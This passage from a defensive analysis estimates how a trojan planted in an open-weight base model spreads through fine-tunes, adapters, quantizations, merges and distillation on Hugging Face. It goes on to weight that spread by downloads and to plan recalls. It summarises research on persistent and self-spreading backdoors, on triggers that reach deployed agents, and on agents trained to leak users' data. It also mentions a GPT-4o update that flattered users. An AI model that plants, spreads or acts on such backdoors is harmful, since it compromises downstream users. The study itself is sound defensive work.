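*MetaBackdoor* trained adapters that gave Gemma-3-4B a working trojan, with attack success rates of 97–100%. If an adapter can hold a whole trojan, it can probably also override one in the base model. A derivative made with an adapter therefore inherits the trojan's weights and is likely, but not certain, to inherit its behaviour.

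Cui and colleagues repeated their second round of training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, without examples of the original task but with some of the weights frozen. The persistent trojan stayed at 100%, compared with 67% when all the weights could change.

There are two reasons not to rely too much on that result. Training the partly frozen model still changed some of the original weights, whereas adapter training changes none. The partly frozen model also learned little programming, solving 9.8% of the test problems compared with 45.8% for the fully trained one, so it may have kept the trojan because it had changed so little. An adapter that performs well on its new task might preserve less of the trojan.

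### Quantization

A simple calculation shows why quantization usually doesn't erase a trojan made up of many tiny weight changes, even though it slightly shifts nearly every weight.

Suppose planting the trojan shifted 4,096 weights by a tenth of a rounding step each, all in the direction that favours the malicious output. Because the weights start at different distances from the points where rounding switches to the next value, about one in ten will cross such a point and end up a full step further in that direction. The others will round to the same value as before, so the total shift is still about 410 steps. Rounding also adds an error to each weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps. These errors are close to random and mostly cancel out, so over 4,096 weights they typically add up to only about 18 steps.

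The argument does not hold at very low precision. Two bits allow only four values, so the errors are large compared with the weights, and the model loses some of its ordinary abilities as well. Some quantization tools also choose how to round by checking the model's accuracy on sample text, which is unlikely to contain the trigger, so rounding may damage the trojan slightly more than other behaviour.

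Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their 8-bit and 4-bit models mostly behaved like the originals. At 2 bits, jailbreaks and prompt injections succeeded much less often in two small models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, while models with 7 and 8 billion weights changed little. The small models may have become worse at following instructions, including an attacker's, rather than safer. A trojan that has to produce something complicated, such as a correctly formatted command, could fail for the same reason.

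Quantization can also activate a dormant trojan, as it did in the Llama-3.1-8B case described earlier. Fine-tuning can do the same. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered model can seem harmless until a user fine-tunes it on ordinary data.

### Merging

Averaging a trojaned model with a clean one halves the trojan's change to the weights but does not necessarily halve the attack success rate, because a model produces whichever output scores highest or close to it.

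Suppose that on a triggered input, a clean model scores the normal answer 4 points above the malicious one, and that the trojan adds 10 points to the malicious answer. The scores are on the logarithmic scale that language models use, so equal scores mean equal probabilities. If the trojan's effect shrinks in proportion to its parent's share of the merge, the malicious answer appears this often:

| Trojaned parent's share | Lead of the malicious answer | Attack success rate |
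|---|---|---|
| 100% | +6 | 99.8% |
| 50% | +1 | 73% |
| 33% | −0.7 | 34% |
| 20% | −2 | 12% |

A trojan twice as strong, adding 20 points, would still succeed 99.8% of the time in an equal merge of two models. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why one merge can leave a trojan almost intact while another nearly removes it.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar all-or-nothing pattern in their eight merged models. The models' scores tended to match those of either their best or their worst parent, and were rarely close to the parents' average. On hallucination, for example, two merged models came close to their best parent and one was about as bad as its worst.

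When all the parents of a merge have inherited the trojan from the same base, averaging them could partly restore a trojan that fine-tuning had weakened. If two fine-tunes have moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions, their average is about 29% closer to the base than either of them. This argument comes from geometry, not from a test on trojans, but it is a good reason to use a high survival rate when every parent has the trojan.

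### Distillation and synthetic data

Distilled models are outside the family tree, but they might still pick up a trojan's behaviour from the answers they learn from. The same could happen whenever developers train a model on synthetic data (text written by another model). An estimate should list these models separately.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poison spreads this way. They poisoned 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, asked them ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the attacker's content. They tried five known types of trojan for each of three goals: getting around safety rules, giving negative feedback and refusing requests. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the trojan worked on at least 84% of triggered inputs. But the attacker's content appeared in at most 0.45% of the answers to ordinary questions, and in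 five combinations it never appeared.

This is because ordinary questions seldom contain the trigger or touch on the poisoned topic. Liang and colleagues checked more than four million questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% of the questions in any set were relevant. Poisoning the original model more heavily would not help the attacker much, because the student's developer chooses the questions.

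Liang and colleagues conclude that students trained on such answers are unlikely to be affected. The percentages may slightly understate the risk. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and 0.45% of 100,000 answers is 450 examples. However, few of those examples would include the trigger. A student could learn some of the unwanted content from them without connecting it to the trigger, in which case it would not have the trojan.

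Poison designed to spread was much more effective. When Liang and colleagues adapted the same 15 attacks to spread, the attacker's content appeared in 22–79% of the answers. They report that student models trained on such data became about as vulnerable as the original poisoned models.

The adapted attacks often worked less well in the original model. In one case, the attack success rate for negative feedback fell from 99.5% to 57%. A mixed version regained most of the lost strength in the original model, but Liang and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee a high success rate in the student. Users and developers can also notice the attack much more easily, because it puts the attacker's content into a large share of ordinary answers.

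### From attack success rates to survival rates

The attack success rate in a single derivative doesn't show what share of derivatives have a working trojan. Suppose 100 developers fine-tune the same trojaned base, and the attack success rate averages 40% across their models. The trojan might work on 40% of inputs in every model, or on all inputs in 40 models and none in the other 60. With a 10% cut-off for survival, the trojan survives in all 100 models in the first case and in only 40 in the second.

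Cui and colleagues' results cover 12 combinations of trojan and model, which is enough for a rough estimate of survival. With a cut-off of 10%, all 12 trojans worked at release and nine (75%) still worked after the first round of fine-tuning. With a cut-off of 50%, ten worked at release and seven of those (70%) survived.

The 75% reflects which trojans the researchers chose to test, so it is not an average for trojans in the real world. A quarter of the combinations used a trojan built to persist. All three persistent trojans survived the first round, but only one of the three naive ones did. An investigator who knows nothing about the attacker has to consider both types, though someone who went to the trouble of compromising a major base model has a strong motive to use a trojan that lasts.

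The same data also show how many trojans survive two rounds. If 75% survived each round independently, about 56% would still work after two. With the 10% cut-off, at least nine of the 12 (75%) still worked, which supports the earlier point that multiplying average rates understates reach. But with the 50% cut-off, five of the original ten still worked, almost exactly the 49% that multiplication predicts. The size of the error therefore depends partly on how well a trojan has to work to count as surviving.

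There is little evidence on longer chains. Results from two rounds of fine-tuning in models with at most 1.5 billion weights are weak evidence of whether a trojan would survive in a model that someone has fine-tuned three times, merged and then quantized. Estimates for deep descendants are therefore much less certain than those for direct children.

### Survival rates for an estimate

In the rates below, a trojan that worked in the parent counts as surviving if it still succeeds on at least 10% of triggered inputs in the derivative. Only the row for full fine-tuning is based mainly on measurements of trojans in derivatives. The rates in the other rows are judgements based on the evidence listed, and better tests could change them considerably.

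The low column is for a naive trojan, and the high column is for one built to persist or, in the last row, to spread. Since every descendant of a compromised base inherits the same trojan, an investigator should use the same column for the whole tree in any one estimate. Mixing columns across branches would make the errors seem to cancel out when they actually add up.

| Operation | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
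|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Measured. In the first round of Cui and colleagues' tests, one of three naive trojans, nine of 12 trojans overall and all three persistent ones survived. Agents tested by Boisvert and colleagues also kept theirs. |
| Adapter training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Inferred from the frozen base weights, the partly frozen model of Cui and colleagues, and the small changes in 16 real models tested by Chen and colleagues. |
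| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Inferred from the rounding calculation and the mostly unchanged behaviour of four models tested by Chen and colleagues. |
| Quantization to 2 bits | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Inferred from the same four models, of which the two smallest changed sharply. |
| Merging, one parent with the trojan | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Inferred from dilution and the all-or-nothing results of eight merges tested by Chen and colleagues. |
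| Merging, all parents with the trojan | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Inferred from the geometry of averaging. |
| Distillation or synthetic data (outside the family tree) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | Inferred from Liang and colleagues, who found little ordinary poison in synthetic data but a lot of the kind designed to spread. |

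## Weighting by use: from descendants to applications

Applying survival rates to a list of descendants gives the expected number of models with a working trojan. Most of those models have hardly any users, and a trojan in a model that nobody runs does no harm, so an estimate of harm has to weight each model by how much people use it. Downloads are the most widely available measure of use, though a rough one.

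### Where the downloads go

In the June 2025 data of Chen and colleagues, the 49,648 models with at least one derivative drew about 82% of all downloads, while the 540,838 derived models drew about 15%. That works out at roughly 28,000 downloads per base model and 500 per derivative. The two groups overlap, because 24,464 derivatives had derivatives of their own. The other 516,000, at the ends of their branches, drew only about 6% of downloads. (Chen and colleagues rounded their totals, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12%.)

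They also split each chain of descent into three equal parts. Models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads, and models in the last part averaged 1,029. This ratio of 456 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference, because a popular base model starts thousands of chains and may be counted once for each.

Downloads are just as concentrated in Hugging Face's own figures for 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's August report, 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million model repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, gives the same percentages.

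Two related figures are less reliable. In its spring report, Hugging Face attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. But in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the study the report draws on, 49.6% is the share of 2,875 models, the combined top 200 from each of 265 weeks. The August report also put 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. *Economies of Open Intelligence* had found 851,000 a year earlier. A model's lifetime total can't fall, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of these models, the two counts must use different definitions.

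Weighting by downloads can greatly change an estimate. The next table uses invented download counts for the toy tree, with 80% going to the base model and most of the rest to one popular quantization.

| Model | Downloads | Probability that the trojan works | Expected downloads with a working trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| Quantization of the base | 12,000 | 0.95 | 11,400 |
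| Adapter on the base | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Fine-tune of the base | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| One quantization of the fine-tune | 2,000 | 0.475 | 950 |
| Another quantization of the fine-tune | 400 | 0.475 | 190 |
| Merge of the fine-tune with a clean model | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | **95,510** |

The trojan works in 3.5 of the six descendants on average, or 58%, but in 96% of downloads. Whether it survives the fine-tune makes a large difference to the number of affected models but little difference to the number of affected downloads, which is 99,170 if it survives and 91,850 if it doesn't. For a base with this pattern of use, an investigator should spend more time finding out who downloads the base and its most popular quantization than estimating survival rates in distant descendants.

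For some base models, the chat version is more popular than the raw checkpoint. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, two of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 were 4-bit copies of small Llama and Qwen chat models. A trojan in the raw Llama or Qwen checkpoint would have had to survive both chat training and quantization to reach users of those copies.

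### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in a repository as a download. By default, it counts requests for a configuration file such as config.json. This avoids counting a large model once for each of the many files that hold its weights. But HEAD requests also count, and these ask only for information about a file, for instance to check whether a saved copy is up to date. A server that already has the model can therefore add to the count whenever it restarts, without fetching any weights.

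Hugging Face counts each GGUF file downloaded from a repository as a separate download. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads, although according to the documentation, most people take only one file. Raw download counts for repackagers may therefore be somewhat too high.

Adapters cause another kind of double counting. Running an adapter normally adds one download to its own repository and one to the base model's. The base model's count therefore includes people running its adapters, and summing downloads across the whole tree counts those people twice.

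The hub can also miss real downloads. In a forum thread titled *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a user reported that downloads through Git and Hugging Face's own Python library didn't show up in a model's total. The user had added a placeholder config.yaml as an experiment, and said that requests for that file were counted.

### Correcting the counts

The team behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* included Hugging Face staff and worked from the company's internal logs. It made four adjustments:

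- It counted at most one download per user per day, so that a machine requesting the same model every few minutes would not swamp the data.
- It left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than a million models but only 2.4% of downloads.
- For many results, it counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Old models get a great many requests from automated software that nobody has updated. For example, the test system of vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model, which has few real users.
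- For some results, it credited a derivative's downloads to the base model and its developer.

Limiting the count to one download per user per day suits almost any estimate, but outsiders can't do it. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* points out that removing repeat users and automated systems takes more detailed data than the public count provides. Raw counts may be far higher than corrected ones. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. The corrected total for 851,000 models over five years was only 2.2 billion. Some of the difference must come from growth, but much of it is probably the same machines repeating the same requests.

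The one-year window is harder to justify for a blast-radius estimate, because it also removes the real users of older models. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on the hub date from 2022 and none from 2026, so the window would exclude all current downloads of at least those thirteen. An investigator can calculate the total with and without the window and treat the two results as rough lower and upper limits.

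Automated tests need separate treatment because their risk depends on the kind of compromise. A trojaned model can do no harm if the test system only checks that it produces some output and then deletes the result. A malicious file, however, could run code on the test machine, which may hold passwords or access tokens.

Crediting every derivative's downloads to the base would assume that a trojan survives every step, which the weighting in the table above avoids.

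These corrections also limit the estimated reach of any one checkpoint through its own downloads. With the one-year window, no single model had more than 2.9% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

### The repackagers' share

Repackagers have a much larger share than any one model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives three repackagers' shares of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025: lmstudio-community (16.4%), comfy (5.4%) and mlx-community (2.6%). These add up to 24.4%, though the paper's text gives the total as "over 22%". lmstudio-community had more downloads than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined.

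A repackager mostly just passes on a trojan that is already in a base model. The trojan reaches the repackager's copy of that model, with a survival rate of about 0.95 for 4-bit or 8-bit quantization, but does not affect the account's other models. An attacker who took over the lmstudio-community account could tamper with copies of many unrelated models, though this would affect only new downloads.

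The publisher's own copies may be a small share of those available. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. These figures count repositories, and Qwen's 54 may be far more popular than the average conversion. But with so many copies held by others, Alibaba could not withdraw a bad Qwen model from GGUF users by replacing its own files. GGUF is also spreading quickly, with the number of repositories that declare it as their library up 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for transformers, the standard Python library for running models.

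### Tracing models into software

A download shows that someone fetched a model, but not what they did with it. Investigators can find out by searching public code for the model's name. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracing 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe.

They took the list in January 2026 from Protect AI's Insights DB, whose scans Hugging Face shows on its model pages. They searched GitHub for the exact name of every flagged model. They also looked for software packages built from the matching code, derivatives that declared a flagged model as their base, and Spaces whose code mentioned one. The table shows the totals and the results for one popular example, lxyuan/distilbert-student.

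| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Total extent | lxyuan/distilbert-student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories | 594 mentions in 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Container images from five repositories |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 models | 24 models |
| Hosted applications (Spaces) | 657 | 1,239 applications | 82 applications |

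The example is a small model that labels text as positive or negative, with over 655,000 downloads. The scanner flagged it because its weights are in pickle, an old Python format that can run code when loaded. One of the 449 repositories belongs to activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Its Hugging Face plugin refers to the model, and the project publishes container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs. A company that installs one of these images may not know that the model is part of it.

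Derivatives were the least used route. The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, an average of about 55 each, while distilbert-student alone had 28 times that total. Counting only descendants to measure these models' reach would have missed more than 5,000 code repositories.

That ratio won't hold for every base model. Only 0.8% of the flagged models had any known derivatives, while a major base model can have tens of thousands. The flagged models are also mostly obscure, so their numbers can't be scaled up to estimate how many applications use Llama or Qwen.

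Nguyen and colleagues stress that a mention in code does not mean the model is deployed either. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny dummy that Hugging Face made for testing software. When the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests, 817 repositories remained. The number that run a flagged model could be lower, because some of the remaining code may never run. It could also be higher, because the filter removed real products written in other languages, including the activepieces plugin, and a search for exact names misses programs that build the name at runtime or read it from a separate settings file.

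The dangers they studied are also mostly different from trojans. Among the 289 flagged models whose use they examined most closely, 237 had unsafe file formats and 59 could run harmful operations while in use, with some overlap. None had been flagged as a backdoor, and the scanner does not look for poisoned training data at all. The difference affects how to read the numbers:

- A program can often avoid an unsafe file by loading only safetensors, a format that holds weights and no code. This setting offers no protection against a trojan in the weights, so more of the applications that load a trojaned model would be exposed.
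- The scanner had flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives (10%), but this says little about how often a trojan would survive. Saving a fine-tuned model as safetensors removes the unsafe code and keeps the weights. Most of distilbert-student's derivatives had also never been scanned.

Nguyen and colleagues extracted the recurring patterns in how programs load flagged models and found no check of the model's hash or origin in any of them, so programs like these would not detect replaced weights.

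### Applications that use a derivative

Searching for a base model's name finds only the applications that use the base directly. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) instead started with 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face, listed the models each one used, and traced those models to their parents and derivatives.

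Only 2,008 of the applications named their models, so almost half could not be traced. Those 2,008 used 2,975 different models, 42.8% of which were fine-tunes of some other model. An investigator who searched only for the names of original base models would miss many exposed applications, so the search has to include the names of descendants, starting with the most downloaded.

Most of the 2,975 models (2,059) appeared in only one application each. The image generator FLUX.1-dev, among the most used, appeared in 64, or about 3% of the applications that named their models. Ma and colleagues collected similar numbers of applications from most of their 36 categories instead of taking a random sample, so the 3% is not an estimate for the whole hub. The figure also excludes applications that use one of FLUX.1-dev's roughly 32,000 derivatives.

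Applications also need to be weighted by use. Nearly two-thirds of the sampled applications had 50 likes or fewer, while 64 had more than 1,000. Likes are a poor measure of how many people use an application, but they suggest that a few applications account for most of the exposure, just as a few repositories account for most downloads.

### What public data leave out

Even a complete search of Hugging Face and GitHub would miss most commercial use. A company's private fine-tune may run on a thousand machines and still appear in public data as one download and no descendants. Good security practice can make this use even harder to see, since a company that keeps a checked copy of the model in its own storage, as Unit 42 recommends, doesn't need to download it from Hugging Face again.

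The company may not have good records of its own. Hugging Face shows administrators how much data each member of their organisation has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories or versions. After a compromise, an administrator would have to search the company's network logs, code and servers to find out whether anyone had used the bad checkpoint.

Another gap is hosted inference, in which a provider runs an open model on its own servers and sells access to it, so one download can serve millions of people. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such providers, publishes usage rankings, and Lambert and Brand use its data alongside downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects the same source because its users and choice of models are limited and the rankings favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter's data can show that a model is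 in commercial use, but not its market share.

Hugging Face's figures also exclude copies on other hubs. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's statement that its open models had more than 3 billion downloads worldwide in six months, and compares this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta during 2026. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, while "worldwide" may include Chinese hubs such as ModelScope, so the comparison could exaggerate Alibaba's lead. Downloads from other hubs could be a large part of the total for a Qwen model containing a trojan.

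All these gaps leave real use out of the download counts, while automated requests inflate them. These errors don't cancel out predictably. Public downloads probably overstate exposure for a small, old model included in many test systems, and probably understate it for a large language model that a few cloud providers run for their customers.

### When a deployed trojan can do harm

A trojaned model in a live product is dangerous only if the trigger can reach it and the model's response has consequences. Both conditions depend more on the application than on the model.

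An attacker can write the trigger into any text that the application takes from strangers, such as emails, product reviews or web pages. An application that reads only a company's own records is much safer from a rare secret phrase. But some triggers don't need an attacker to supply them. An innocent user can type a common phrase, as with the poisoned chat templates that Düzgün found, and ordinary long inputs could meet the length condition in *MetaBackdoor*.

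The harm a trojan does depends on what the system does with the model's output. A trojan that makes distilbert-student label a bad review as positive produces a misleading rating. One in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 could raise a chosen document in search results. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained could send a user's private data to an outside server, because they had tools for sending data. A trojan that reveals secrets only in the model's written answers achieves little if those answers go only to staff already allowed to see that information. A person can also complete the attack, for example by running malicious code that a model has suggested. Filters, limited permissions or a human approval step can stop the damage even when the trojan works perfectly.

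These conditions can greatly reduce the number of applications at risk. Suppose that 1,000 code repositories name a trojaned base model and 300 of them run it in a live system. If 40% of those systems read text from outsiders and 20% can take a harmful action, multiplying gives 300 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 24 systems.

Multiplying the two shares is correct only if the features are unrelated, and they probably aren't. An agent that can send emails usually reads them too. If every system able to take a harmful action also reads outside text, the answer is 300 × 0.2 = 60, two and a half times the multiplied estimate. An investigator should check both conditions together in a sample of real applications, starting with agents that read material from strangers and can act without asking anyone.

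## How fast reach grows, and what can be withdrawn

An estimate of reach is out of date by the next day, because developers will have built more models on the compromised base and more people will have downloaded it. An investigator therefore needs to know how many descendants existed when the trojan was found, and how many of them can still be fixed or taken down.

### Counting descendants by date

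The family tree already contains the necessary dates, because Hugging Face records when each repository was created.

1. Sort the descendants by creation date.
2. For each day since the compromise, count the descendants that existed by then. This gives the growth curve of the tree.
3. To get a curve of expected reach, add each descendant's survival probability on its creation date instead of adding 1.
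4. Read off the value on the day of detection.

If the trojan was in the base model at release, its reach starts growing then. If an attacker replaced the files later, its reach starts growing on the day of the replacement, and only models made after that day count, except for adapters, which count regardless of when they were made.

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest trees in their data and found S-shaped curves. Growth starts slowly, steepens, and then levels off, as often happens when something new spreads through a network. A week's delay in finding a trojan therefore exposes the most additional models during the steep part of the curve.

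All models from before March 2022 have the same creation date, so an old tree seems to begin with a sudden jump. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) leaves out GPT-2 and the BERT models for this reason. A list made today also omits deleted models, although people may still be running them. In the weekly snapshots of Chen and colleagues, the ten largest clusters gained 1,385 models a week and lost 238, or about one lost for every six gained.

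### Growth rates of real trees

Between 12 March and 2 July 2025, FLUX.1-dev's cluster gained about 630 models a week and Llama-3.1-8B's about 185. Both base models were already seven to eight months old when this period began. Their clusters had previously gained an average of about 710 and 330 models a week, so FLUX.1-dev's growth had hardly slowed and Llama-3.1-8B's was still more than half its earlier rate.

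A whole model family gains derivatives faster than a single model, but that growth is spread over many checkpoints. Qwen gained 1,260–1,470 new derivatives a week in the first seven months of 2026, based on the daily rate in a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Hundreds of Qwen models share that growth, so few of them can have grown as fast as FLUX.1-dev did in 2025.

These rates seem to conflict with a widely repeated finding that interest in open models lasts about six weeks. The finding comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which used the comments and pull requests (proposed changes) on 1.12 million models. Activity peaked at the start, fell sharply over the first 50 days, and lasted 43.49 days on average. Hugging Face cites the result in its spring report as evidence that engagement peaks almost immediately after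 release.

These findings don't conflict, because Choksi and colleagues measured discussion of models, and people keep building on a model long after they stop discussing it. An investigator who assumed that a base model stops gaining derivatives after six weeks would have missed most of the models derived from Llama-3.1-8B. The six-week figure is more useful for judging how many people will see a warning on a model's page.

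The first quantized copies can appear on the day of release. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) covers 15 notable releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026. Thinking Machines released the largest, Inkling, which has 952 billion weights, at 16 bits and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, at the same time. Tencent released Hy3 on 2 July, and official GGUF copies followed within eleven days. Unofficial copies may have appeared sooner.

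Such copies can quickly overtake the original in downloads. Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model released on 21 June, had 1.14 million downloads by mid-July, while its official GGUF repository had 1.79 million. A tree can therefore have millions of downloads after three or four weeks, even if it still has few members.

### Fitting a growth curve

A fitted curve fills in dates without data and gives a rough forecast. Bhandari and colleagues adapted a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tunes of a base model t months after its release is

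c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1 and fitted the other three numbers to each base model:

- λ, the relative fitness, sets the ceiling. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the count approaches e^λ − 1. A ceiling of 20,000 requires a λ of about 9.9.
- μ, the immediacy, sets the timing. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
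- σ, the longevity, sets how long growth continues. A small σ means a short burst, while a large one means a long tail.

Because Φ is in the exponent, the count at Φ = 0.5 is far below half its ceiling. With a ceiling of 20,000, it is about 140.

The formula fitted most base models well but failed for a minority with sudden jumps, for which the fitting procedure returned absurd values. Some had a λ of 100,000 or more, which would imply more fine-tunes than there are atoms in the universe. An investigator who gets a result like this should use the raw counts instead.

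Forecasts from a short record are especially risky. Bhandari and colleagues applied the same formula to 20 days of downloads of DeepSeek-R1 and predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Chen and colleagues counted only 1.7 billion for all models on the hub in June 2025, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high. Past downloads are also harder to date than past derivatives. Hugging Face publishes download totals without a history, so Bhandari and colleagues had to record them every day from September 2024.

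### Detection after two weeks or six months

The next table shows a curve for Llama-3.1-8B that passes through the cluster's sizes on 12 March 2025 (10,919) and 2 July 2025 (13,875). With an assumed ceiling of 20,000, this gives μ = −0.48 and σ = 1.63.

| Time since release | Descendants |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 70 |
| One month | 450 |
| Three months | 3,900 |
| Six months | 9,000 |
| One year | 14,300 |

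The early figures are much less certain than the later ones, because both data points come from after the seventh month. With a ceiling of 30,000, the curve gives 460 descendants after two weeks and 9,200 after six months. With a ceiling of 15,000, it gives none after two weeks and 7,800 after six months. In all three cases, the six-month figure is at least 20 times the two-week figure.

The work for each model also gets harder over time. After two weeks, most descendants are likely to be direct children, and their owners are probably still active. One person could write to all of them. By June 2025, when the tree was eleven months old, most of its models were two or more steps from the base. Each extra step adds another link to a parent that could be missing, and an owner may have to wait for someone else to rebuild the parent before rebuilding their own model.

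Even after six months, each week adds about 310 descendants on this curve, so it is worth stopping new downloads as soon as there is good evidence of a trojan, before anyone has finished mapping the tree.

Nobody has publicly found a trojan in the weights of a major base model, so it is unknown how long detection would take. Düzgün's scan caught Mir2k's files four days after the first upload, but it would have missed a trojan in the weights. An attacker can also keep a payload inactive at first, as Mir2k did.

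### Flagging the base

To recall a compromised model, its publisher can start by filling in new_version, a field in the model's Hugging Face repository that points users to a replacement. Chen and colleagues found the field in only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1%, although 8% of models had at least one commit after release that appeared to change more than the documentation. Most publishers who change their models don't use the field, so users have little reason to look for it.

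A link to a better version may not persuade people to switch. In *Making Your Weights Great*, the developer remyxai describes linking an older model, SpaceQwen, to its successor, SpaceThinker. SpaceThinker performed better on its documented task, but users still preferred SpaceQwen, which had more downloads. This is one developer's experience, and a security warning might be more persuasive than a claim of better performance.

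Blocking access works faster than a notice because software that requests a missing repository fails, and the software's owner has to find out why. But this affects only users who still fetch the base. In the toy tree, removing the base stops the adapter from loading on any machine without a saved copy of the base. The other five descendants keep working, and expected reach falls only from 3.5 to 2.6.

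Deleting the page as well makes the rest of the recall harder. In an average week of Chen and colleagues' record, 127 base models disappeared. They had 299 direct derivatives, and their removal broke 1,440 chains of descent. This left those derivatives unchanged but harder to find. It is better to save the family tree first, then block the weights and leave the page up with a warning and the hashes of the compromised files.

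### Finding the descendants and warning their owners

The methods for repairing missing links matter more in a recall than in an estimate, because nobody can warn the owners of descendants that are missing from the map, while an estimate can be statistically corrected for them. Since time is short, the search should begin with the most downloaded descendants and those with the most descendants of their own.

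A warning on the base model's page does not appear on the pages of its derivatives. Security scans don't make up for this, since the scanner in Nguyen and colleagues' study flagged few derivatives of flagged models. Someone has to contact the owner of each derivative separately, usually by opening a discussion on that derivative's page.

Many owners may never answer. Only 8.5% of the models that Choksi and colleagues examined had any comments or pull requests, and activity on an average model involved 1.96 people. They also found that communities move from one release to the next. For example, users of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, gathered around each new model and then abandoned its page. After six months, notifying people directly would probably work better than posting a notice on a page they no longer visit.

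Some publishers can contact the people who download their models. Meta makes people request access to Llama 3 and provide personal details, so it could write to everyone who downloaded the model from its own page. But Choksi and colleagues found comments directing people Meta had turned away to copies that others had uploaded. Meta would have no contact details for anyone who used those copies.

### Replacing or retesting

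Each owner then has to rebuild the model from a clean base or show that the trojan no longer works in it. Rebuilding has to proceed down the tree, because a new quantization of a trojaned fine-tune would still have the trojan. The difficulty depends on the operation:

- A quantization is easy to replace. Anyone with the clean parent can run the same software again.
- An adapter can load the clean base if the shapes match, but its behaviour on weights it was not trained on is uncertain. Its owner should test it and may have to retrain it.
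- A fine-tune requires the original training data. In Chen and colleagues' sample, only 11 of the 41 models marked as fine-tunes named a dataset. If the owner of one of the other 30 has lost interest, nobody else can easily rebuild it.
- A merge requires a clean version of every affected parent, as well as the recipe.

Retesting takes much less work if investigators know the trigger, because they can add it to a few hundred ordinary inputs and measure the attack success rate in each descendant. They should also try variations, since a descendant might respond to a slightly different cue. If they know only that the base was tampered with, a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a descendant is unaffected.

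Removing the trojan from the existing weights would avoid the need for a clean base. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and added work on removal in 2022. It concludes that removing a trojan completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods tested can weaken a trojan, but defenders can't be certain that nothing remains, so rebuilding from clean weights is safer wherever possible.

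### Removing copies

A company that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw it completely. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI took the faulty version out of use by restoring the earlier one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because other people have the weights.

Most copies of a popular open model on Hugging Face may belong to people other than its publisher, as The AI Wire's figures for GGUF conversions of Qwen models show. Hugging Face could disable those copies, but not copies on other sites (such as the timdedid file on Ollama), in company storage or on laptops.

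A recall misses the descendants that investigators don't find and those whose owners don't act. Suppose, using invented figures, that a base model has 9,000 descendants on the hub and investigators find 60% of them, or 5,400. If a third of those owners replace their models, the recall fixes 1,800, or 20% of the total. If Hugging Face instead disables all 5,400, it stops new downloads of 60% of the descendants, but it also takes down many models in which the trojan had not survived. The company might therefore prefer to disable the most downloaded ones and give the other owners a deadline for retesting. Neither approach affects copies that people have already downloaded.

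### Five defences applied to the toy tree

The next table shows the effect of five defences on the toy tree when the base model is released with a trojan. Without any defence, expected reach is 3.5.

| Defence | Expected reach left | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | 3.5 | The publisher signs the trojaned weights without knowing |
| Complete bills of materials | 3.5 | They list all six descendants, but nobody acts on them |
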